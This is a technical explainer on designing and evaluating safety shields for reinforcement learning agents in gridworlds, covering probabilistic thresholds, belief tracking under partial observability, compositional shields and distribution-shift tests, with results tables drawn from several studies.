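As counted earlier, an obstacle that may stay put or move one cell can be in any of 25 cells after three steps. An obstacle that has to move can be in (k + 1)² cells after k steps, or 16 after three. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, each move changes the colour of the obstacle's cell, so after three steps it can only be on cells of the opposite colour to its starting cell. On a 7-by-7 grid with the obstacle starting in the centre, 25 cells are 51% of the map and 16 are 33%.

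The effect of this growth depends on how the shield plans. A cautious shield may allow a move only if the agent could follow it with a fixed sequence of moves that, at each step, avoids every cell the obstacle could have reached by that step. If the obstacle starts at the centre of the 7-by-7 grid and may stay or move at each step, it could be in any cell after six steps. A cautious shield that looks six steps ahead therefore finds no acceptable sequence, wherever the agent is, and blocks every action.

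The elimination procedure is less restrictive because it lets the agent react to the obstacle. On the same grid, it keeps all 49 × 48 = 2,352 collision-free states. If the obstacle is next to the agent, the agent can step into another neighbouring cell, which is two cells from where the obstacle was and so out of its reach. If the obstacle is farther away, the agent can wait.

Reacting to the moves of two such obstacles is not enough to guarantee that the agent avoids them. An agent in a corner with an obstacle on each open side might collide whatever it does. Two pursuers that work together can force an evader into a position like that from anywhere on an open rectangular grid, so the procedure removes every state. Two obstacles on random walks would rarely trap the agent this way by chance, but a shield that guarantees zero collisions has to allow for every sequence of moves they might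 make. In the four-cell corridor without its bay, the procedure removes all 12 collision-free states even with a single freely moving obstacle.

Slips have a similar effect, because an agent beside an obstacle may slip into it whichever action it chooses.

An experimenter can restore the guarantee against collisions by adding refuges or restricting how the obstacles move. Researchers also often weaken the safety rule. Krasowski and colleagues describe legal and passive safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by another party does not count against the agent. A report of zero collisions under such a rule may therefore leave out some actual collisions.

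### Replace zero with a risk threshold

A probabilistic shield allows actions whose risk is low enough. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′)

where m(s′) is the probability of an eventual collision from s′ if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows the action if

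risk(s, a) ≤ δ

where δ is the threshold. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

In the earlier fork example, the short route has a 4.9% chance of collision and the detour has none. A 5% threshold allows both routes, but a 4% threshold blocks the short one.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available instead. Their shield allows an action if

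δ × risk(s, a) ≤ lowest risk of any action in s

so a higher δ makes the shield stricter, the reverse of Pranger and Könighofer's convention. At the fork the lowest risk is zero, so any δ above zero blocks the short route. The relative rule is more permissive where every action is dangerous. If the safest action has a risk of 10% and another has 15%, a δ of 0.5 allows both and a δ of 0.8 allows only the safest. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses a relative threshold, but calculates the risk over the next few steps while the agent is moving instead of preparing the whole shield in advance.

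Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, in which the player wins by collecting every dot in a maze before a ghost catches it. The shield looked 10 steps ahead. They measured win rates over 300 training episodes.

| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | 584 s |
| 17×6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 1,072 s |
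| 17×10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 3,681 s |
| 27×25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 19,941 s |

In the largest maze, the average score still rose from −129 to 340. Because the mazes grow along with the number of ghosts, the table can't show how much of the decline is due to the ghosts alone. Jansen and colleagues explain that, with a 10-step lookahead, the player can't avoid being encircled by three or four ghosts for long enough to finish the game. A shortcut in their calculation may contribute, since they compute the risk from each ghost separately and combine the results as if the dangers were independent. This can understate the risk when, for example, the agent is in a corner with an obstacle on each side and could dodge either one alone but not both.

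### A threshold per action does not limit the whole episode

The definition of risk assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current move, but the agent may instead take another small risk at each later step. Suppose it walks beside a hazard and could turn away at any time. With the slips in the earlier example, each step has a 1.25% risk, so a 2% threshold allows every step. Over 20 steps, the agent has a 22% chance of colliding.

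A shield can also fail to keep an agent safe if its lookahead is too short. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a task called Crossroads, in which the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier one with a higher reward, then follows its choice for 100 steps. The shield normally allows an action if the agent can stay safe for the whole lookahead with a probability of at least 95%. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, 40.1% of the trained agents' episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, 0.0% were unsafe, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

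In a second task, Gravity, the agent visits checkpoints near a well that may drag it in. Lengthening the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 gradually reduced both the share of unsafe episodes, from 47.1% to 1.5%, and the average reward, from 24.61 to 1.24.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) limits the risk of the whole run with a shield that starts with an allowed probability of violation and tracks how much remains. The shield restricts the agent's action probabilities so that the expected allowance after each step never exceeds the current one. If the allowance at the fork is 1%, the agent may take the short route with a probability of at most 0.01 ÷ 0.0491, or about 20%. This is nearly the same mixture of routes as under a collision budget of 0.01, but the shield enforces it from the first episode, provided that its model is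 correct.

### Score a shielded agent

Even an agent that acts at random has no collisions behind an exact shield. A collision count of zero therefore does not show what the agent has learned, and the report needs other measurements.

One measure is how often the shield intervenes. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the probability that the agent's own choice falls outside the allowed set, averaged over the states that the shielded agent visits. With replacement, the experimenter can count the replaced actions. With masking, the agent never proposes an unsafe action, so the experimenter can instead record how much probability the policy gave to the blocked actions before the mask removed them. Krasowski and colleagues based their measure for masking on the size of the allowed set, and it is not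 directly comparable with their replacement rate.

A high intervention rate may mean the agent often chooses unsafe actions or the shield is too strict. Testing the same agent without the shield helps to distinguish these explanations. If the agent then collides often, the interventions were preventing collisions, and the agent depends on the shield. If it rarely collides, many of the interventions were probably unnecessary.

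Test results for a probabilistic shield also need to include the fallback rate, the share of steps on which no action met the threshold. Brorholt and colleagues set the threshold at 5%, but in a task where an aircraft must avoid another, 8.3% of the final policies' episodes were unsafe. The shield used its fallback rule most of the time in that task, so the 5% setting did not describe its actual behavior.

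The goal rate shows whether the agent can still do its task with the shield on. A shielded random agent is a useful baseline, because a trained agent that reaches the goal no more often has gained little from training. Comparing successful trips with the shortest route that satisfies the safety rule gives the number of steps lost. In the fork example, a rule against all collisions lengthens the shortest trip from 6 steps to 10. If the shielded agent averages 13 steps, the other 3 are due to its training or to an overly strict shield.

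The experimenter should also state whether the shield covers exploration. Brorholt and colleagues chose 5% of training moves at random from all actions, including blocked ones, because a strict shield early in training could keep the agent from discovering that some parts of the map are safe. Collisions during training in such a test do not show that the shield has failed.

A comparison with an unshielded agent favours the shielded one, because the shield starts with a model of the grid, while the unshielded agent has to learn about hazards by colliding with them. In a plain grid where the only task is to reach a goal, a planner with the same model could often compute the best safe route without learning. Shields are more useful when safety depends on only a small part of the task. In one Pac-Man maze, Jansen and colleagues needed about 10¹² states to describe the positions of the player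 and the ghosts, but 10⁵⁰ to describe the full game, which includes every combination of remaining dots.

### Give the shield a wrong model

Pranger and Könighofer added slippery tiles and moving adversaries to MiniGrid, and their software automatically generates the shield's model from the environment's definition. In one test, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping north or south depending on the tile. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents had few violations in training, while the unshielded agent kept slipping into the lava even after its reward had become reasonable. In another test, with a patrolling adversary and a threshold of zero, the shielded agent learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary. The results are averages over five runs.

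Generating the model automatically prevents many mistakes, but it also guarantees that the shield and the simulator agree. With a threshold of zero, a test without collisions then confirms that the proof is valid and the code works. To test how well the shield works when its model doesn't match the environment exactly, the experimenter has to introduce errors into the model deliberately.

In the corridor, a small error in the shield's model of the obstacle can make the shield allow unsafe moves. The shield is built for an obstacle that always moves left, so it lets the agent wait in cell 4 behind the obstacle. If the obstacle can also stay put or move right, only 9 states are safe instead of 11. The two states that are no longer safe have the agent in cell 4 and the obstacle in cell 2 or 3, where the obstacle could turn round and trap the agent against the end wall.

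A wrong slip rate causes a similar error, even though the possible moves stay the same. A shield set to a 5% slip rate calculates a 4.9% collision risk for the short route and allows it under a 5% threshold. If the true slip rate is 10%, the actual risk is 9.6%.

Unexpected behaviour is especially dangerous with the shield designed by Alshiekh and colleagues. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so their procedure counts any state in which the environment has departed from the model as a win for the agent. Once an obstacle makes a move that the model doesn't allow, every action therefore counts as safe and the shield stops blocking anything. A test should include at least one such move and record whether the program raises an alarm, stops the agent or continues without protection.

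Two of the 2026 studies tested shields that had to learn their probabilities from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared a shield that used the true probabilities with shields that estimated them from 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. The tasks included the Colour Bomb grid and a version of Pac-Man. Some shields used a point estimate, the single most likely value for each probability, while others used an interval and assumed the worst value within it.

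With small and moderate samples, agents using point-estimate shields earned high rewards but often fell short of the required safety level. Agents using interval shields met that level but earned less reward until more data was available. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that the program could not construct a shield.

The short-route example shows why point estimates fail. A step beside the hazard has a 1.25% chance of collision, so 20 samples of that step have a 78% chance of including no collision. The point estimate is then zero, and the shield treats the step as harmless. A 95% interval from the same 20 samples extends to 17%, and a shield that uses that upper bound would block the step under any ordinary threshold. The study's intervals are wider still because the 95% confidence must cover every transition in the model at once.

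The measured safety levels are less precise than the theory behind them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used three random seeds and evaluated safety on 15 episodes. A policy that completes 15 episodes without a violation could still have a true violation rate as high as 18%. Their method also needs samples of every action in every state, which a simulator can supply without risk. A robot would have to try dangerous actions to collect the same data, and the resulting collisions should be included in the count of training collisions.

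Brorholt and colleagues gathered the data during training instead. They gave their program the possible moves but not the probability of each outcome, and it normally recomputed the shield after every 1,000 episodes. They repeated each setting 100 times and used a model checker to calculate exactly how safe the final policies were. In most tasks, agents committed about as many violations during training with the learned shield as with a shield based on the true probabilities.

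However, assuming the worst did not always make the agent safer. In the aircraft task, the cautious shield kept the agent on an imperfect route it had tried early, because the untested alternatives looked riskier. Recomputing the shield more often did not reliably help either. In Antlion, where the agent has to get past a stationary predator and may slip towards it, 9.7% of the final policies' episodes were unsafe when the shield was updated every 250 episodes, compared with 3.7% when it was updated every 1,500. In Gravity, the more frequent updates reduced unsafe episodes from 3.5% to zero, but also reduced the average reward from 11.02 to −2.32.

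## Test agents that see only part of the grid

The shields described so far use the true positions of the agent and the obstacles. When the agent sees only part of the grid, it or its shield must work out from past observations where the obstacles could be.

### Track an obstacle that is out of sight

Suppose a side corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5, and the agent has to cross it at cell 3. A wall hides cells 4 and 5 from the agent. At each step, an obstacle in the corridor stays put with probability 1/2 or moves left or right with probability 1/4 each. If it tries to move into an end wall, it stays in place. The agent sees the obstacle in cell 3 and waits. One step later, cells 1 to 3 are empty, so the obstacle must be in cell 4.

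After that, the agent can no longer be certain, but it can keep a belief, a probability for each cell. Karkus and colleagues build the standard update rule into a neural network. In the notation of the POMDP definition, it is

b′(s′) = η × O(z | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

where b is the old belief, b′ is the new one and the sum runs over all states s. The sum predicts where the obstacle will be, the factor O(z | s′) discounts positions that don't fit the new observation, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

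From cell 4, the obstacle moves to cell 3 with probability 1/4, stays with probability 1/2 and moves to cell 5 with probability 1/4. If the agent again sees nothing, the obstacle cannot be in cell 3, so the probabilities for cells 4 and 5 rescale from 1/2 and 1/4 to 2/3 and 1/3.

| Steps since the agent last saw the obstacle | Belief in cell 4 | Belief in cell 5 | Belief support | Chance that the obstacle enters cell 3 next |
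|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | {4} | 25% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | {4, 5} | 16.7% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | {4, 5} | 12.5% |
| 4 | 3/7 | 4/7 | {4, 5} | 10.7% |

If the agent keeps waiting and keeps seeing nothing, the risk of crossing levels off at about 9.5%.

The belief support is the set of positions with a probability above zero. Its update rule, as *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* gives it, needs no probabilities:

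B′ = {s′ : some s in B can lead to s′ under action a, and z is possible in s′}

In the corridor, the support stays at {4, 5} from the second step on, so it doesn't show that the risk of a collision is falling. A strict shield doesn't need that information, because it blocks any move with a collision probability above zero. It makes the agent wait until the obstacle reappears in cell 1, too far away to reach cell 3 in one step. A probabilistic shield with a 12% threshold would let the agent cross after the fourth step, but it would need the probability of each of the obstacle's moves.

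### Why the agent needs memory

Suppose the agent stands at a junction between two branches that both lead to the goal. At the start of each episode, the simulator puts a trap in one branch at random. The agent can't see into the branches from the junction, but it can see into both from a lookout cell one step to the side, which connects only to the junction.

If the agent steps to the lookout, sees the trap and steps back, the junction looks the same as it did before, so an agent without memory must follow the same rule as before. If the rule is to go to the lookout, it walks back and forth until time runs out. If the rule is to enter a branch, it picks the wrong one half the time, and choosing at random doesn't improve those odds. An agent that remembers its last observation has no collisions and takes only two extra steps.

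Remembering only the last action would not be enough here, because the agent would know that it had been to the lookout but not what it saw there. It is enough in some other tasks. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning* (Barfuss and Mann, 2021) analyses an agent that has to alternate between two states but cannot observe which one it is in. Without memory, the agent's best policy is to act at random, which earns an average reward of 0. When it remembers its last action, it learns to alternate and earns the maximum of 1.

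The simplest way to give an agent memory is to include a fixed number of recent observations in its input. A recurrent network, such as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), compresses the whole history into a list of numbers that it updates at every step. A transformer, like the one Jeddi and colleagues used, can use information from individual earlier steps. A world-model agent learns to predict what will happen next and bases its actions on the internal state it uses for those predictions.

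The tester can compare agents' memories by moving the lookout further from the junction, so that each agent has to remember what it saw for more steps. The distance at which collisions rise towards 50% shows how long an agent's memory lasts. An agent that stacks the last four observations will fail abruptly once the lookout observation is no longer among them, whereas a recurrent agent may get worse gradually.

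### Vary only the view

To measure the effect of limited sight, the experimenter trains agents with different views, such as windows of radius 1, 2 and 3 and the whole grid, while keeping the task, layouts, slips, step limit, collision rule and budget the same. The experimenter then repeats the comparison with moving obstacles.

The tests with fixed obstacles need a new layout for each episode, because an agent that has memorised a route may do equally well however much of the grid it sees. The agent must also have the same information about its own position in every view, because not knowing where it is and not seeing obstacles are separate difficulties.

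A wider window also makes the agent's input larger, which can change how fast it learns. The experimenter can avoid this by always giving the agent a picture of the whole grid, with unseen cells marked as unknown. The full-view agent should have the same memory as the others, or the comparison will measure the effect of memory as well as that of sight.

Suppose agents that see the full grid collide in 2% of episodes with fixed obstacles and 6% with moving ones, while agents that see only a small window collide in 5% and 20%. The small window then adds 3 percentage points to the collision rate when obstacles are fixed and 14 when they move, so its effect is 11 points larger with moving obstacles.

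Each view also needs its own learning settings. Barfuss and Mann studied an 11-cell grid with an exit worth 1 point and a cell worth −1 point directly below it. An agent with full sight learned the best policy with little random exploration and a discount factor of 0.99, which gives distant rewards almost full weight. It did worse with more exploration and a discount factor of 0.4.

When the agent could sense only whether there were walls to its east and west, the order reversed, and the agent earned more reward with the short-sighted, more random settings. Barfuss and Mann explain that a memoryless agent may need some randomness when different cells look the same, and that planning for distant rewards may not help when the agent doesn't know where it is.

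Even with its best settings, the limited agent earned about a tenth as much reward as the agent with a full view. Remembering one past action or one past observation halved the gap in the best achievable reward and changed which settings worked best. An experimenter who reuses settings tuned for a full view would therefore attribute to the narrow view losses that better settings could have prevented. The study calculated the average course of learning from equations instead of training agents on individual episodes. It measured reward, so the size of the effect on collisions is unknown.

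### Separate the cost of the view from poor learning

A limited view can make some collisions or delays unavoidable. Others occur because the agent hasn't learned the best policy for its view. To tell the two kinds apart, the experimenter needs to know the best result any policy could achieve with that view.

In the junction example, suppose the trip takes 6 steps when the agent can see the trap from the start. With the limited view, the best policy visits the lookout and takes 8 steps, without collisions. If a trained agent averages 9 steps and collides in 10% of episodes, the limited view accounts for two of the three extra steps, and poor learning accounts for the third and all the collisions. Without the lookout, any policy that enters a branch would collide half the time, so a 50% collision rate would not be evidence of poor learning.

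A POMDP solver, a program that plans from a model of the grid and the agent's sensors, can provide the missing benchmark. Carr and colleagues note that finding the policy with the highest expected reward is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Solvers therefore usually approximate that policy. The solver's result shows that an agent with the same view can do at least that well, though a better policy may exist.

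An algorithm can always determine whether some policy avoids every failure and reaches the goal with probability 1. The computation time grows exponentially with the size of the model in the worst case, but programs can find the answer for small grids. If such a policy exists, the agent's limited view alone doesn't make collisions unavoidable.

The experimenter can also train the same algorithm with the belief as its input. The belief summarises what the agent has already seen and done, so it gives no advantage over a perfect memory and leaves the best possible result unchanged. If the agent then performs well, its earlier failures came from remembering or interpreting its observations poorly. If it still performs badly, the cause may be unsuitable settings or too little exploration or training. Revealing the whole grid is a different test because it gives the agent information that no memory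 could provide.

Karkus and colleagues studied grids with static obstacles, where the agent has a map but doesn't know its own position. They trained several networks to imitate the same set of a solver's successful trips, then tested the networks on 500 new grids.

| Method | Success on random 30×30 grids | Success on one fixed grid |
|---|---|---|
| QMDP, the solver | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| QMDP-net, a network with a built-in belief update and planner | 98.6% | 98.6% |
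| The same network with an LSTM in place of the belief update | 22.2% | 97.0% |
| An ordinary image network with an LSTM | 19.4% | 98.4% |

The solver's result shows that an agent with the limited view could succeed at least 97.6% of the time on the random grids, so the ordinary network's failures were almost entirely a learning problem. Replacing only the belief update caused nearly the whole drop, so the built-in planner was little use without a good estimate of the agent's position. On the fixed grid, generic memory was enough. These success rates are for agents that learned by imitation, so they don't measure how often a reinforcement learning agent would collide.

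QMDP also shows why a solver's result may not be the best possible. It calculates how good each action would be if the agent could see everything, then averages those values using the belief. This assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the next step. At the junction, an agent that follows QMDP and has a wait action would wait forever instead of going to the lookout, because QMDP assumes the agent will learn the trap's location either way and waiting takes one step fewer.

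QMDP succeeded in 37.3% of trials in Hallway2, a standard navigation problem that exposes this weakness. QMDP-net succeeded in 82.9%, even though it had learned from QMDP's successful trips.

### Shield every state that remains possible

Carr and colleagues built a shield based on the belief support. Their program first finds the winning supports, from which some policy can, with probability 1, avoid every failure and eventually reach the goal. The shield allows an action only if every support that could follow is also winning, whatever the agent observes next.

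Including the goal in this definition matters because a shield that only prevents failures can let the agent enter a dead end or leave it with no allowed actions. Even with the goal included, the shield can't force the agent to finish, since the agent may take safe but pointless steps forever. The guarantee of reaching the goal therefore applies only to agents that keep trying every allowed action. This guarantee has no deadline, although a shield can be built for a fixed number of steps instead.

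The program doesn't need probabilities or rewards, but the full guarantee holds only if the model contains exactly the transitions that can occur in the real grid. If the model wrongly includes a door, for example, the shield may let the agent into a room that has no other exit.

A shield that only has to prevent failures can use a model with extra transitions, because they only make it more cautious. A missing transition is dangerous because the shield will not guard against it. The paper's formal definition correctly requires the model to include every real transition, but a sentence introducing the theorem reverses this and requires every transition in the model to exist in reality.

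The model must also match the agent's sensors. Suppose a sensor fails to detect the obstacle in cell 3 of the side corridor. If the model rules out missed detections, the belief support no longer contains cell 3, and the shield stops guarding against the obstacle's true position. If the model allows missed detections, the support keeps cell 3, but the shield must block many more moves.

### Violations with and without the shield

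Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six tasks, five of which appeared in the earlier comparison of test settings. In the sixth, Rocks, the agent must tell a valuable rock from a dangerous one, collect the valuable one and deliver it.

| Task | States | Time to compute the shield | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | 331 | 19 s | Collecting a dangerous rock |
| Refuel | 270 | 6 s | Hitting the obstacle or running out of battery |
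| Evade | 4,232 | 142 s | Being caught by the faster robot |
| Avoid | 5,976 | 167 s | Being caught by a patrol |
| Intercept | 4,705 | 116 s | Letting the robot escape |
| Obstacle | 37 | 2 s | Entering a trap |

The last column is based on the tasks' descriptions and penalties. In Rocks and Intercept, a safety violation is not a collision with an obstacle, so the violation counts below include events other than collisions.

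They used five learning algorithms: DQN, DDQN (a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating the value of actions), PPO, discrete soft actor-critic and REINFORCE. Soft actor-critic rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, and their version used an LSTM. REINFORCE updates the agent after an episode ends, making the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Their violation counts are for REINFORCE.

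| Training condition | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 (63%) | 1,023 (20%) |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 (37%) | 502 (10%) |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 (0.5%) | 5 (0.1%) |

The percentages are based on the assumption, explained earlier, that each count is a total over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks. The published caption doesn't mention repeated training runs, so the table doesn't show how much the counts vary with the random seed.

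In both removal conditions, the shield was fully on for the first 1,000 episodes, so all the training violations occurred in the remaining 4,000. The violation rate after sudden removal was therefore about 47%, not far below the 63% of an agent that never had a shield. This is probably because the shielded agent had never tried the blocked actions and so had not learned their consequences.

To remove the shield gradually, the program applied it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. The agent then occasionally took an action the shield would have blocked and received the penalty, while the shield still covered most of its other steps. Only 27 violations occurred during training, or 0.7% of the 4,000 episodes, and the reward stayed close to that of the permanently shielded agent. Five violations occurred afterwards, so a task with no tolerance for failure still needs the shield, although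 Carr and colleagues' abstract describes such agents as remaining safe.

### Why the unshielded agents failed

For comparison, the researchers made all six tasks fully visible. REINFORCE then quickly learned the best policy in every one, even without a shield. They conclude that partial observability makes learning difficult. The shields show that a policy with the limited view could avoid every failure in these tasks, so the limited view did not make any of the violations unavoidable. It could still slow the agent down or keep it from finishing before the step limit.

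Learning without a shield was difficult partly because the agent had few successful episodes to learn from. In Obstacle, a random agent without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average, and 95% of its episodes ended with a large negative reward. With a shield, a random agent couldn't crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps, so REINFORCE had successful episodes to learn from almost immediately.

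The agents' input also affected their performance. Carr and colleagues gave REINFORCE a plain network without memory. In Obstacle, even with a shield, REINFORCE needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn from the current observation alone, but it learned quickly when given the belief support. However, the belief support did not make an unshielded agent safe. One unshielded agent received the observation, the belief support and the list of actions the shield would allow, and it still did much worse than a shielded agent given only the observation.

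One decision in Obstacle shows how an agent can have the right information and still crash. The available information placed the agent in one of several cells across two columns. DQN valued moving south highest, at 784, compared with 733 for moving west. Moving south was good from the first column but could lead to a trap from the second. DQN had learned about this danger, since it valued the same move at −456 when the agent was known to be in the second column. The agent still moved south because the move looked good on average, and it hit a trap. The shield would have blocked the move because it was unsafe from one of the possible cells.

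In Avoid, the unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner that the patrols couldn't reach. Its average reward was about −100, the total for 100 steps at −1 each, while the best policy earns 991.

The graphs that average all six tasks partly hide such failures. Carr and colleagues rescale each task's reward so that the highest possible value is 1. For Avoid they add 1,000 and divide by 2,000, which gives the agent in the corner a score of 0.45. An agent that runs out of time in Evade gets 0. The average score could therefore rise because more agents reach the goal or because more agents stay in the corner in Avoid.

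The researchers also tried rewarding the agent for getting closer to its target. Agents learned faster at first, but the final result could be worse, apparently because the extra reward encouraged unshielded agents to take risks.

The pattern was broadly the same across the five algorithms, although DQN and DDQN struggled to find the best policy. The study mostly used default settings from a software library and did not tune them for each task. Better tuning might have reduced the unshielded agents' failures, since the best settings in Barfuss and Mann's grid depended strongly on the agent's view.

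### Where the shield helped little or did harm

In Evade, the shield barely improved the agent's reward. It often blocked nothing, and when it did block a move, the agent usually had an equally good alternative or could use a step to scan the whole grid. Many of the blocked moves had only a small chance of causing a collision, so an unshielded agent that made them was rarely caught. A strict shield blocks these moves just as it blocks moves that are almost certain to cause a collision. This is correct under a rule against all collisions, but blocking low-risk moves has little effect on average reward.

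The goal in Evade was also hard to find. A random agent reached it in about 1% of episodes without a shield and in only 8% with one. A shielded agent can therefore train for many episodes before it receives its first reward.

Very short episodes in Refuel favoured the unshielded agent. The distance of each move is uncertain, so an agent needs some luck to reach the goal on one charge. The shield made its agent go back and recharge whenever it was about to travel too far from a charging station, so the shielded agent might need several attempts. The unshielded agent could risk running out of charge, and it often reached the goal in under 13 steps. The shield's disadvantage shrank as episodes grew longer. A test with a short step limit would make the shielded agent look poor at a task it can complete safely given more time.

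### Shield a larger grid in parts

The number of belief supports grows so fast that a single shield is practical only for small grids. *Compositional shield synthesis* therefore divides the grid into parts and computes a smaller shield for each. In Obstacle and Refuel, the parts are the four quadrants. In Evade and Intercept, they are the 16 combinations of the agent's quadrant and the other robot's quadrant.

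Each part includes the states just beyond its border, so that its shield can check moves that leave the part. During an episode, each shield tracks the possible states within its own part, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields allow. If the agent could be in either of two quadrants, the shields for both restrict its actions.

| Task and grid | States in the full grid | Time for a single shield | States in one part | Total time for all parts |
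|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6×6 | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 16×16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20×20 | 401 | Timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 10×10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel, 16×16 | 4,609 | Timed out | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade, 8×8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Evade, 10×10 | 16,391 | Timed out | 7,121 | 1,609 s |
| Evade, 16×16 | Timed out | Timed out | 14,501 | 9,601 s |
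| Intercept, 10×10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16×16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The time limit was 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Dividing the grid does not help in the smallest version of Obstacle, but in larger grids it makes the calculation several times faster and produces some shields that could not be computed without it.

The paper's figures show much smaller increases in environment size than the two orders of magnitude it claims over earlier methods. The largest grid with a shield grew from 257 to 401 states in Obstacle, a factor of 1.6, and by factors of 3.8 in Refuel and 5.1 in Intercept. For Evade, the full count is unknown, but 16 parts of 14,501 states each would total at most about 232,000, roughly 22 times the largest grid that a single shield covered. The claim might hold for belief supports, but the table doesn't count them.

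The safety proof shows that any action allowed by all the shields avoids failure, but not that such an action always exists. Suppose the agent can't tell which of two cells it is in, and the cells are on opposite sides of a border. If one shield allows only left and the other only right, the agent has no permitted move. A test of this method should therefore count the steps on which no action is allowed by all the shields.

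Agents with either kind of shield had no violations. During training, 90% of runs succeeded with a single shield and 75% with the divided one, and both reached 95% afterwards. The unshielded agents succeeded in 25% of runs during training and 40% afterwards. Their violation counts, 3,153 and 1,023, are the same as in the earlier study, even though this one used four tasks instead of six. The researchers probably copied those two numbers, so they are not new evidence.

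### A rover that learns without a model

Both kinds of shield need a model of the grid. Shahrooei and Baheri (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method that does without one. It extends SARSA, an algorithm that learns the value of each action from the reward and from the action the agent takes next. Their version for partially observable tasks, SARSA(λ), also passes credit back to earlier actions. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

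Q(o, a) − β × U(o, a)

where o is the current observation, Q is the action's estimated value, U is a risk score and β sets how cautious the agent is. The risk score rises when the action's share of the estimated values no longer matches the latest learning targets. It therefore measures how unsettled the estimates are, not how close an obstacle is. An action that always hits an obstacle can have a low risk score once the agent has learned its value, and only the collision penalty in Q then discourages it.

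The test used a simulated rover on a 10-by-10 grid with three fixed obstacles. The rover could move in eight directions and veered into a neighbouring direction on 10% of moves. It could detect an obstacle only when next to it, and then it identified the obstacle's exact cell with probability 0.6 and otherwise received only probabilities for the nearby cells. The rover lost 10 points for a collision and 2 for any other move outside the goal, so hitting an obstacle was no worse than taking four extra steps.

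| Test | Collisions, standard SARSA(λ) | Collisions, risk-averse version | Average return, standard | Average return, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10, lower uncertainty | 2,805.73 | 2,663.48 | −155.04 | −149.96 |
| 10×10, higher uncertainty | 9,039.29 | 8,948.18 | −247.70 | −264.00 |
| 30×30, higher uncertainty | 30,026.71 | 30,026.71 | −1,020.70 | −1,024.74 |

The risk-averse agent had 5% fewer collisions in the first test and 1% fewer in the second, where its return was also lower. According to the text, it had slightly fewer in all three tests, but the table lists identical counts for the largest grid. Two separately trained sets of agents are unlikely to have the same count to two decimal places, so one of those entries may be a copying error. The agent's 5-point improvement in return in the first test is also uncertain, because both standard deviations exceed 100.

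Shahrooei and Baheri acknowledge that the risk score becomes unreliable when different states look alike, because the value estimates then mix several situations. In a fully visible grid with a cliff, the same approach cut failures by 70%, from 72.74 to 21.74. That grid had different hazards and rewards, so limited visibility may not have caused the weaker result. Running the rover again with its obstacles visible would test this directly.

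## Test the agent on layouts and movements it has not met

An agent can pass a test on a fixed layout by memorising a route. For this reason, *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) uses four layouts of Island Navigation instead of the original one. Each has its own start, goal and water cells, and one is chosen at random for every episode.

A quick check for memorisation is to replay the moves from one successful episode in the others. If the replay does as well as the agent, it is possible to pass the test without looking at the obstacles.

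An agent trained on four layouts can still memorise a separate route for each, although this is harder than memorising one. The experimenter has to test it on layouts that never appeared in training to find out whether it has learned to avoid obstacles in general.

### Change the grid step by step

A distribution shift is a difference between training and testing conditions. A single large shift can show only that the agent fails somewhere, so testing the trained agent on a series of smaller shifts, each applied separately, is a better way to find out what it depends on.

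| Change after training | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A hazard moves by one cell | Whether the agent responds to the hazard or repeats a route |
| A new random layout | Whether its way of avoiding obstacles works in other arrangements |
| More obstacles | Whether it finds another route, or waits, when the usual gaps close |
| Faster obstacles | Whether it keeps a larger distance when it has less time to react |
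| A new movement rule, such as pursuit instead of a random walk | Whether it relied on one kind of motion |
| A smaller view | Whether it becomes more careful when obstacles appear later |

An agent can fail these tests by following a rule that was safe in training. For example, waiting two cells away from the nearest obstacle is safe if obstacles move one cell per step, but not if they move two.

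The agent's own speed can matter as much. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) tested a conventional controller that follows a planned path at a fixed speed through simulated maps with static obstacles. The share of maps on which it reached the goal fell from 96.8% at 1 metre per second to 61.7% at 1.5 and 24.9% at 2, because it could not slow down before tight passages.

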